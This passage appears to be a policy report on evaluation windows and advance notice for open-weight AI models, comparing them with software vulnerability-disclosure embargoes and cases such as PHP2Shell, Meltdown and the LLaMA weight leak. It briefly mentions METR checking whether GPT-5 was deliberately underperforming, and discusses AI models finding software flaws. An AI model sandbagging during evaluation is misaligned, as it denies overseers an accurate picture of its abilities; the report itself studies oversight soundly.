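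The other document is AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event listed speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio. As quoted by miclchen, AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". This statement is stronger than the Code's but applies to a narrower set of models. AEF-1 is also a private standard, and testers have an interest in asking for more time, though they know better than most how long their work takes.

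*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's other conditions. Testers need enough technical access and computing power, as well as control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results. A developer can therefore meet the 20-day figure and still leave testers unable to evaluate the model adequately.

Among the windows with known durations, only METR's four weeks of access to GPT-5 reached 20 business days, and METR's work took 15 of them. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-day standard. Several of these tests took place before either document existed, so they can't count as breaches. A short window after July 2025 does not automatically break the voluntary code either, because the code gives the figure as an example. Still, the comparison shows that common practice is far from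 what both documents describe as reasonable.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. These testers can use public benchmarks and standard attacks, but usually have no time to design new methods, build tools around the model or repeat failed tests. Charnock and colleagues base this argument on what testers have time to do, and do not compare what the same testers found in one week and in four. They acknowledge that longer windows need more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay releases.

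Testers can do more in a short window when the developer gives them better information. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, access to GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A tester without this information may have to spend days resolving the same doubts.

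### What testers of open weights need

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With *black-box access*, testers send the model requests and read its answers. They may also see its reasoning or use a version without refusals. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and lets testers fine-tune it on their own data. *White-box access* gives them a full view of those calculations and full control over the fine-tuning.

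METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. It could use the final model and a version OpenAI called "railfree", and could read the model's raw reasoning. This access was generous for a closed model, and roughly matches or exceeds what customers of a closed model can do.

Black-box access would be too little for testing an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads the weights gets white-box access. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for such models. The Code's signatories also undertake to match the skill of the relevant misusers in drawing out a model's abilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one method.

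A window of 20 business days seems less generous for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because testers have to fine-tune the model before they can measure what the altered version can do. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss did no fine-tuning of their own. Four weeks is probably enough for a team that has practised its methods on an earlier model, but a team starting from scratch may need longer.

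Deep access carries security risks, which closed-model developers often give as a reason to refuse it. Testers could leak trade secrets or, in extreme cases, help someone reconstruct the weights. An open-weight developer has less reason to worry about the weights, since it plans to publish them within weeks, but an early leak would end the window before testers had finished. The testers' own materials, including any copy of the model they have trained to be as harmful as possible, are also dangerous and need protection long after the release.

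The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers fine-tune the model through a controlled interface, or invite them to work on its premises. Either arrangement leaves fewer copies to guard. Testers have more independence if they can run the model on their own machines, but those machines need protection as strong as the developer's. Signatories to the Code commit to keeping a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored, encrypting the weights in storage and transit, and setting up alerts for unauthorised copying. A small nonprofit may take weeks to put these measures in place, so the developer should decide where the model will be hosted before the evaluation window opens.

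Whoever controls the computers a model runs on controls much of the test. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests on its own. Still, testers who work on a developer's servers can lose their access when the window closes, even if their last result needs follow-up.

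Once a model's weights are public, outside testers no longer depend on the developer for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three reports from 2025 on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), all with "no company involvement". METR didn't need permission for these tests and had no release date to meet, but its findings came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

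European regulators can demand deeper access than most private testers get. A draft EU regulation on the Commission's own evaluations defined access to include model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the change. The final regulation, which took effect on August 10, 2026, governs official evaluations, so private testers still have to negotiate their own terms.

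The terms of outside testing also cover what testers may say. As with gpt-oss, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on secret information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR worked under the same kind of agreement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

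For an open-weight model, when testers can speak matters as much as what they can say, because a report published with the weights comes too late to delay the release. A developer could reserve the right to remove trade secrets from the report but leave the conclusions to the testers. It could also agree with them in advance on whom they may warn, and how soon, if they find something dangerous.

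## How long secrets are kept in software vulnerability disclosure

Testers who find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model have to decide whom to warn and how soon. People who find flaws in software have faced a similar decision for decades, and most now practise *coordinated disclosure*, reporting the flaw privately so that a fix is ready before the public learns of it. Their rules are the closest precedent for a notification window, though parts of them fit open-weight models badly.

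### One flaw from report to update

On August 10, 2026, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in VirtualBox to its maker, Oracle. In disclosure terms, Project Zero was the *finder* and Oracle the *vendor*. Oracle had 90 days, until November 8, to get a fix to users. According to *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, Oracle released a fix on September 15, after 36 days, and the first known user had it the same day. Under the team's rules, the technical details then stayed private for another 30 days, until October 15, which gave users time to install the update before attackers could read how the flaw worked.

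Some cases also need a *coordinator*, for instance when a finder can't reach the vendor or when many vendors share the flaw. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff check a report, decide whether to take the case, and contact the vendor. They plan to publish 45 days after they first try to contact the vendor, unless they agree on another date with the finder.

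A fix protects nobody until someone installs it. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes between hosted services and software that people install themselves. A company that runs a service can repair it without telling anyone, but one whose customers install its software usually has to announce the fix, which also alerts attackers.

### The standard periods

The limits on secrecy vary widely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cover the whole period from report to publication. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for linux-distros, a private mailing list for the makers of Linux operating systems. Those rules cover only the last part of that period.

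| Who sets the limit | Longest normal period | What happens without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report | CERT/CC publishes anyway |
| Project Zero | 90 days from telling the vendor, plus 30 days after a fix | Project Zero publishes on day 90 |
| linux-distros | 14 days from telling the list; under 7 preferred | For flaws in the Linux kernel, reporters must wait for a fix before telling the list |

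CERT/CC announced its 45-day disclosure rule in October 2000 and still uses the same wording. It considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, when no responsible body publishes flaws, the people who find them get frustrated and publish them to force vendors to act. CERT/CC shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw and extends it if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

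Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so it would publish the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 on day 77. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for another 14 days, and the team then publishes the details on day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

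Project Zero's list suggests that most vendors can meet this deadline. On November 3, 2026, it showed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median repair time of 42 days. Only three repairs took more than 90 days, but 28 took more than 45, so about half would have missed CERT/CC's limit unless the vendors had worked faster. These figures leave out 44 reports that were still open and within their deadline, and they can't show how long the vendors would have taken without a deadline.

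Another six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including two that Project Zero had reported on March 17. A deadline makes delay embarrassing for the vendor but doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the vendor's own researchers found the flaw.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces each vulnerability report within about a week of making it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the team wanted to help companies that build other firms' code into their products. These companies may not hear that a fix exists, which adds to the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. With an early announcement, they know to watch for the fix.

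CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives nearly the opposite advice: "Don't tease," because in CERT/CC's experience a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find it. Project Zero keeps its descriptions vague to avoid this, but 25 of the 44 open reports in November concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files. Attackers could learn from that which code to examine, but not what flaws to look for. Neither organisation offers data on whether the warnings help defenders more than attackers.

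The linux-distros limit is so short because the list's members have less to do. They make Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems assembled largely from other people's software. By the time they hear of a flaw in the kernel (the core of the system), the kernel's developers have already written the fix, and the members only have to test and package it. Openwall tells people who report flaws to consider what the members could reasonably do before the embargo ends. It admits only distributors with a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, because a slower distributor's users would hardly benefit from a week's notice.

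In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) conceded that a fourteen-day embargo can be too short for processor flaws, which can affect several operating systems whose makers are used to much longer embargoes. He thought it was partly luck that hardly anyone had brought such a case to the lists.

The Linux kernel security team handles the earlier stage, before a fix exists. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* set a default of about seven days from report to disclosure and gave the team the final say on the date. In a later version, *security-bugs.rst*, the team says its only interest is getting bugs fixed, and it leaves coordination between distributors to the linux-distros mailing list.

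Finding the right people to contact takes up 80% of the kernel security team's work, according to Tarreau (2026) in *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's instructions for people reporting vulnerabilities. An AI developer that started looking for contacts only after its testers found something dangerous could similarly lose much of its notification window to the search.

### When many vendors share a flaw

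A flaw in a component that many companies use is harder to keep secret and slower to fix. FIRST, an association of security response teams, drafted advice for such cases after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that affected a large part of the internet. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016) calls a component's supplier the *upstream* vendor and the companies that build it into their products *downstream* vendors. The finder tells a vendor, which warns the vendors upstream and downstream of it. Security companies prepare ways to detect attacks, and users install the fixes.

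Disclosure can fail at any stage. In an example from FIRST, OpenSSL's developers fixed another flaw in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a security problem until May 2016, so they could not have warned anyone in time. Companies that had installed the whole new version were protected 11 months earlier than those that copied over only the fixes labelled as security repairs.

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) turns CERT/CC's experience with these cases into a protocol called Vultron, whose rules are precise enough for software to help carry out. The people who already know about a flaw decide who else needs to know and when. Ideally, the finder and the first vendor agree on an embargo at the start and then bring in the other known vendors, each of which accepts the embargo before seeing the report. They can also invite a coordinator, outside experts or government agencies responsible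 for critical infrastructure.

Some vendors learn of a flaw later than others. If an embargo has three weeks left and one vendor always publishes within seven days of learning of a flaw, Householder suggests waiting two weeks to tell that vendor, so that its policy doesn't break the embargo. He would also delay telling vendors that are known to leak, in the extreme case until the flaw becomes public. The same caution can apply to vendors that are legally required to report flaws to their government.

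When the parties disagree about the length of an embargo, Vultron's rule is that the shortest proposal applies. If the finder offers 30 days and the vendor wants 90, they already agree on the first 30, so the vendor should accept and use that month to ask for more. If it refuses, it may get no embargo, since the finder is free to publish immediately. Vultron's embargoes are not legal contracts, and any party can leave. The main penalty for breaking one is that others may exclude the offender from later cases.

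CERT/CC acknowledges that larger cases usually take longer to resolve, but its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises considering shorter embargoes when many vendors are involved, because the chance of failure "grows dramatically" with each added party. If each party had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking the secret, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five parties and about 64% with 50. A longer embargo also gives each party more time to make a mistake.

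CERT/CC has another reason to keep embargoes short. In a large case, the original vendor often doesn't know every company that uses its component, so the only way to reach the rest is to publish. A long embargo protects the companies that were told but leaves the others exposed for longer. Householder would publish without waiting for slower vendors once enough of the others have fixes ready. He gives no formula for "enough", but suggests weighing the vendors' market share and the possible harm to public safety or critical infrastructure.

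### Separating skill from luck

A disclosure may turn out well because people handled it well, or because no attacker happened to notice the flaw. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, tried to tell these apart by working out every order in which a disclosure can unfold. Their model has six events:

- the vendor learns of the flaw (V);
- a fix is ready (F);
- users have the fix (D);
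- the public learns of the flaw (P);
- someone publishes a working method of attack, called an exploit (X);
- someone observes attacks (A).

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* gives 70 possible orders for six events: the vendor learns of a flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit is published (X), and attacks occur (A). Six events can be ordered in 720 ways, but the vendor has to learn of a flaw before it can fix it, and has to fix it before users can install the fix, which leaves 120. Householder and Spring also assume that the public learns of a flaw as soon as an exploit is published, and that a vendor who didn't already know learns of it as soon as the public does. These assumptions reduce the number to 70. In the best order, V, F, D, P, X, A, users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw.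 In the worst, A, X, P, V, F, D, the vendor learns of the flaw only after attacks have occurred and an exploit is public.

For a baseline, the model treats every event that could come next as equally likely. Consider the chance that users have the fix before the public learns of the flaw. Attacks can be ignored here, because in the model they don't affect this race. At the start, there are three relevant possibilities: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public does, or someone publishes an exploit, which also tells the public. The vendor therefore comes first one time in three. The fix then has to be ready before either of the other two events, again a one-in-three chance, and so does its installation. The result is

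(1/3)³ = 1/27 ≈ 3.7%,

the figure in CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*. A vendor who manages this regularly is unlikely to be merely lucky. By contrast, the vendor learns of the flaw before anyone observes an attack 75% of the time by chance, so that achievement says little about skill. The model scores each good outcome as −log *f*, where *f* is how often it would happen by chance, and adds up the scores. An outcome that was certain to happen adds nothing, and rarer ones add more.

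CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the model to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. In 2,610 cases, or 97%, Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew of the flaw, compared with 11% expected by chance.

That is good evidence that coordinated disclosure can keep most secrets until a fix exists, but the baseline is easy to beat. Finders and vendors don't act at random, and the practice exists to hold back publication until the fix is ready. The 97% figure also doesn't measure how many users were safe at publication, because people may install a fix long after it is ready. CERT/CC acknowledges that the model treats installation as a single moment, although fixes spread gradually from one machine to the next.

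The model also helps explain why large cases go wrong. Fixes may be ready at different times for different vendors and for each vendor's products. Without coordination, each product is handled separately, and CERT/CC expects the results to look more like chance.

### Where the comparison with model release fails

The Microsoft figure depends on a fix being ready, which has no real equivalent for an open-weight model. A software fix removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. When testers use a model to find software flaws before its release, ordinary coordinated disclosure works well for getting those flaws repaired. But the repairs don't reduce the model's ability to find flaws, and once the weights are public, anyone can use it to look for others. For a biological danger, there may be no vendor who could issue a fix.

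Software embargoes also start with an affected product and a vendor to contact, even if some downstream vendors are unknown. A model that can attack many kinds of software affects nearly everyone who maintains software, including volunteers with no security contact. No model developer could warn them all privately and expect the warning to stay secret, for the reason CERT/CC gives about large cases. The developer could tell a small group about particular flaws, but most others at risk would have to learn from a public warning.

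The biggest difference from model release is that a software flaw exists whether or not anyone discloses it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the disclosure debate to transparency in AI, argues that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone found. An attacker could discover the flaw at any time, and users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. CERT/CC therefore has a case for publishing on day 45 even without a fix. The weights of an unreleased model expose nobody until the developer publishes them or someone steals them, so publishing them on day 45, before defenders are ready, would create the danger they are preparing for.

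The standard disclosure periods don't work as deadlines for releasing weights. People who find vulnerabilities set a maximum period of secrecy because vendors may delay repairs while their users remain at risk. An AI developer is more likely to feel commercial pressure to release a model too soon, so a rule for open weights would need a minimum wait. This argument is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, but even then the developer has reason only to warn defenders quickly, not to hurry its own release.

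### What the precedent can still teach

The disclosure rules are more useful for organising a notification window than for setting its length, because they tie each period to a task. Distributors get up to 14 days to package a finished fix, vendors get 90 to write one, and users get 30 to install it. A developer planning a window should likewise work out what each group needs to do and how long that takes. If maintainers fixed the flaws a model had found at the median pace on Project Zero's list, 42 days, and users then had 30 days to update, the window would last 72 days. This estimate is rough because most vendors on the list are large companies, and a small project could receive far more reports from a capable model than it could handle.

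The order of warnings also carries over to AI models. People who can repair something should hear first, under terms they have accepted in advance, and others should join the group only when they have work to do. Householder requires every embargo to have a definite end date and rules out repeated extensions that would postpone publication indefinitely. For a model, the developer could use that date to review its decision on the weights and publish a warning about the abilities its testers found, whether or not it releases the weights then.

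Separating the two also helps when a secret leaks. Under Vultron, an embargo on a software flaw ends as soon as the flaw becomes public, and vendors should be ready to publish whatever advice they have. Householder adds that the end of an embargo allows people to publish but does not require them to. If news of an open-weight model's hacking ability leaks, the developer should end the secrecy and warn as many defenders as it can, but keep the weights private, because attackers have learned that the model exists but don't have a copy.

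## How embargoes and restricted releases break

Some embargoes end early because a participant publishes by mistake, outsiders recognise a fix in public code, one vendor acts before the others, or the information leaks. The table gives five well-known cases.

| Case | What went wrong | Planned date | Actual date | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogoFAIL | A vendor posted its advisory early | December 6, 2023 | November 28, 2023 | 8 days |
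| Meltdown and Spectre | Outsiders noticed fixes in public code | January 9, 2018 | January 3, 2018 | 6 days |
| Dirty Frag | An outsider worked out the flaw from a public fix | May 12, 2026 | May 7, 2026 | 5 days |
| KRACK | One vendor released its fix first | October 16, 2017 | August 30, 2017 (fix only) | 47 days for the fix, none for the details |
| PHP2Shell | Word leaked out | October 22, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | 2 days |

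People remember these cases because they went wrong, so they are useful for learning how embargoes fail but not how often.

### Mistakes by participants

LogoFAIL was a group of flaws in firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the security blogger Jericho writes that the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on the flaws eight days early and later removed it.

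More people know an embargoed secret than the number of companies suggests. At each company, the developers who write the fix, the security team and its managers need to know, and executives and lawyers may see the report too. Jericho puts the total at a couple of dozen people or more in a single company.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken an embargo. Dell once released a fix for a flaw in AMD firmware and linked to an AMD bulletin that did not mention the flaw. Dell might have published too soon, used the wrong identifier, or fixed a problem of its own.

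### Fixes in public code

Many open-source projects write their software in public, so a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to access. Google's Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers on June 1, 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. Linux developers had to change how the kernel handles memory, and they did much of that work in public without explaining why. Observers began to guess the reason, and Google published on January 3, citing press reports and growing speculation.

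That embargo held for 216 days. The embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, was much shorter. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers on April 29 and 30, 2026, and submitted fixes to the kernel networking mailing list. In an exchange on Openwall (2026), developers date the fix for one of the flaws to May 5. Kim told the Linux distributors' private list on May 7. His timeline, quoted in the Linux.org forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, gives an embargo of five days. It also records an agreement that he would publish his exploit if a third party published one first, and a third party did so that same day.

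This person, who uses the name _SiCk, had no inside information. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, had linked to the public fix without comment, which Jericho says is how Spengler typically marks an unannounced security fix. _SiCk worked out what the fix was for and wrote an exploit. All five days of the embargo were lost, but it had started two days after the fix became public, when there was little left to keep secret.

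Kim then published everything, with the distributors' agreement. The third party had published an exploit for only one of the two flaws, and Help Net Security reported the next day that the other still had no patch. Automatically ending an embargo after a leak can therefore reveal more than the leak did. If some of the testers' findings about an AI model leak, the developer should confirm and correct what is already public, but the leak shouldn't automatically end the embargo on the rest.

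An AI developer could run into the same problem without anyone breaking a promise. If its unreleased model finds flaws in 50 open-source projects, those projects will start publishing fixes, and people who read such fixes for a living may notice them before the developer has warned anyone else.

### One vendor moves first

KRACK was a weakness in the standard that encrypts most Wi-Fi connections. Its discoverer, Mathy Vanhoef, told the makers of the OpenBSD operating system about it on July 15, 2017. At the time, he expected to publish around the end of August. They objected to holding back a finished fix, and Vanhoef let them release it without an explanation. They did so on August 30, but by then publication had moved to October 16.

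Jericho counts this as a broken embargo and blames OpenBSD for ignoring the other vendors. Vanhoef is less critical of OpenBSD because he had given it permission. He later called that a bad decision, because others might have found the weakness by studying the fix, and said he would tell OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes.

The details stayed private for 47 days after the fix became public, until October 16. With Dirty Frag, that gap was two days. Two cases can't establish a trend, and far more people watch the Linux kernel than OpenBSD, but it would be unwise to plan on another 47 days.

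### How PHP2Shell came out

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way for an outsider to run code on a PHP server. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day. PHP's developers had noticed signs of the fault in 2024, but they knew of no way to exploit it and had struggled to choose between several imperfect fixes.

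The fix they finally chose changed 390 files. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates its last revision to October 18. They planned to publish it on Thursday, October 22, at 11 a.m. Eastern time, after distributors had packaged it. Nearly 100 vendors were working towards that date, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board.

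News of the flaws leaked on Tuesday, October 20. Someone posted their official identifiers on the forum Hacker News and later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, although it knew about the Thursday date.

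PHP's team brought the release forward by 25 hours, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. It could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives Wednesday as the original date, but that seems to be the revised date, since Daubois and Greig both say the release moved up by a day.

Then Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, published its fixed copies of PHP at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before everyone else. The foundation objected that attackers could study the fix before other PHP users could install it.

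Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaw. CERT/CC lists evidence of active exploitation as a reason to publish early, so the two men disagreed more about the facts, and who should judge them, than about the rule.

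*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, three days before the public leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. These attempts may not have succeeded, and the foundation knew of no working exploit in circulation when it released the fix. But they make Lorenc's worry more reasonable than Adermann's reply suggests. The worry didn't justify acting alone, because the group had just moved the date and was hours from publishing.

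The leak also gave defenders bad information. The setting most often recommended as a stopgap protected against only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles Daubois read included the official advisory's first recommendation. Some of the exploits in circulation were fakes. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, found that several worked only on specially modified copies of PHP (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

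Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

A group planning a notification window for an AI model should agree beforehand on what evidence would end the embargo, who decides whether that evidence is good enough, and how quickly they must tell the others. Lorenc and Adermann were left to argue about these questions afterwards. The developer should also have a correct public warning ready from the first day, since rumours will spread if it has to write one after a leak.

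### Independent rediscovery

An embargo binds only the people who accept it. CERT/CC warns that anyone else who notices an embargoed flaw can publish on their own terms, and that attackers don't care what date the vendors chose. Jericho describes an old example, a 2009 flaw in Microsoft Windows that at least six people or teams found independently.

Calif and OpenAI each reported the PHP2Shell vulnerability on the same day. Chainguard also found it, on the night of October 16, by giving an AI model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Its discovery was only partly independent, because one of the original researchers had told Chainguard earlier that day that something was coming in PHP, and even that vague hint was enough for the company to know where to look.

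None of these discoveries broke the embargo by itself. Calif and OpenAI reported their findings, and Chainguard joined the group and helped test the fixes before it broke with the group. Rediscovery ends an embargo when the new finder publishes the flaw or uses it in attacks. A vendor that receives a second report of the same flaw should still treat it as a sign that time is short, because attackers may have the same tools as the second finder.

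### A simple model of secrecy

The chance of keeping a secret depends on how many parties know it, how long they must keep it and how likely outsiders are to find it. Suppose that *n* parties know the secret and that each leaks it at a rate of *r* per day. Outsiders find it and publish or exploit it at a rate of *d* per day. The combined rate is *nr* + *d*. If the rates stay constant and the parties act independently, the secret survives a short period Δ*t* with a probability of about 1 − (*nr* + *d*)Δ*t*. Multiplying these probabilities over *T* days gives

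P(secret lasts *T* days) = exp(−(*nr* + *d*)*T*).

This example uses an invented leak rate of *r* = 0.0005 per party per day, or one leak every 2,000 days on average for each party holding the secret. If nobody else can discover the secret independently (*d* = 0), five parties have a 97% chance of keeping it for 14 days, and twenty parties have a 41% chance of keeping it for 90 days. The last column below adds an invented rediscovery rate of *d* = 0.01 per day, or once every 100 days on average.

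| Parties | Days | No rediscovery | Rediscovery at 0.01 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 97% | 84% |
| 20 | 14 | 87% | 76% |
| 5 | 90 | 80% | 32% |
| 20 | 90 | 41% | 17% |

Telling fewer people doesn't make rediscovery less likely. With rediscovery included, cutting the group from 20 parties to five raises the chance of keeping a secret for 90 days from 17% to 32%. Keeping all 20 parties but shortening the period to 14 days raises the chance to 76%.

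If parties join at different times, *nT* becomes the sum of the days each party holds the secret. Ignoring rediscovery, 100 vendors that all learned of a flaw at the start of a 72-day embargo would have only a 3% chance of keeping it secret. If only five knew for the first 60 days and the other 95 joined for the last 12, the chance would be 47%. This supports Householder's advice to delay telling some vendors, provided that they still have enough time to prepare.

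Nobody knows the real rates, because people write about the embargoes that break and rarely count those that hold. To estimate *r*, a coordinator would have to record every embargo, including those that held until the planned date, along with who knew and for how long. If a set of embargoes added up to 60,000 party-days and produced 30 leaks, *r* would be 0.0005. Microsoft's record of having fixes ready before publication is encouraging, but it doesn't include the number of parties or the length of each embargo.

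The formula's assumptions are also too simple. Leaks aren't independent. On October 20, for example, watchTowr confirmed what an anonymous post had revealed. Leak rates also probably rise towards the end of an embargo, when more people know and their preparations become harder to hide. PHP2Shell's embargo failed after 70 of its 72 planned days, and Meltdown and Spectre's after 216 of 222. The formula is useful for comparing plans, but its percentages are not forecasts.

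### Are embargoes dead?

Jericho argues that AI tools have greatly increased the old risk that someone outside an embargo will find the same flaw and publish or attack first, because more people can now find flaws by pointing a tool at a program's code. The blog post quotes a Reddit user who went further and announced "the quiet death of the 90-day disclosure window."

The security company Aisle, which Jericho also quotes, took flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found and showed the relevant code to smaller, cheaper models. All eight models detected the main FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. But Aisle had already picked out the code that contained the flaw. Searching a whole operating system is much harder and produces false alarms that somebody has to check. Between July 1 and October 21, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities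 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

PHP2Shell is evidence both for and against embargoes. Two organisations found the fault on the same day, and a third found it in one night with a basic prompt. Yet the public didn't learn of it for 70 days, during which the developers wrote and tested a fix they had failed to settle on in 2024. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies "almost pulled it off", which is fair, because the embargo lasted 97% of its planned length and the fix was nearly ready when it ended.

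There have also been less publicized successes. Oracle, for example, fixed the VirtualBox flaw before its details came out, though that case involved only one vendor, which is the easiest kind. The title of Jericho's post overstates its argument, since Jericho accepts that embargoes between two vendors are far more likely to hold than those between 20.

Neither side can measure how much attackers exploit a flaw in secret, so 70 days without a public leak doesn't mean the flaw went unexploited.

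AI tools weaken an embargo most once a fix is visible. Dusch points out that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program that contains it, into an exploit much faster than before, and Epoch AI's report on GLM-5.3 and Firefox supports this. Vendors can still expect an embargo to gain them time while they write a fix in private, so the claim that embargoes are dead is wrong about that period. The claim is close to right once the fix is public, because vendors can then expect to gain very little time. It no longer makes sense to leave a fix in open code for weeks while other vendors catch up.

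### Leaks of model weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, with no date set for a public release. The restricted release lasted only a week. By March 3, someone had posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which let downloaders share copies with one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down but did not regain control of the weights.

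In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on January 31 that it was an old Mistral model. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer identify the leaker but not recall the model.

Copies of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, circulated on July 22, 2024, a day before the official release. Meta lost only one day, and it had already decided to publish the weights.

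The gpt-oss leak was milder because it exposed information about the models but not their weights, so OpenAI could still have postponed the release. Around August 1, 2025, four days before the release, screenshots showed since-deleted Hugging Face pages with the models' names and sizes. Some technical settings also leaked.

The Miqu leak came from someone with authorised access, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. A developer that shares weights before release therefore has to worry about the people it gives access to as well as intruders.

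A weight leak permanently ends the pre-release window because nobody can recall the copies. Testers' results can no longer stop the release, and the developer cannot return to staged access. Warning defenders is still worthwhile, though attackers may already be using the model while defenders prepare.

After a warning leaks, an AI developer can correct the rumours and set a new date, as PHP's team could, and can also keep the weights private. The leak may still do harm, especially if it identifies flaws that nobody has repaired. A developer can limit that harm by keeping its general warning about the model separate from its reports on particular flaws, so that a leak of the warning does not expose the reports.

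The secrecy formula also applies to weights, except that nobody can rediscover the exact file. The number of parties is the number of organisations that hold a copy. Defenders seldom need one, because most can work from a written report or use the model through the developer's service.

Hosting companies need the weights early to offer the model on launch day. At the invented leak rate above, giving 20 of them a copy two weeks ahead carries a 13% chance of a leak. The developer should therefore treat the day it hands over the weights as a possible release date, and finish its tests and warnings before then.

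## What advance notice gives defenders

If defenders hear about a capable model before attackers can download it, they can use a comparable model to search their software for flaws, check which findings are real, write fixes, ship them and get users to install them. This work takes a long time, and advance notice is most useful when defenders can finish it before attackers have the model.

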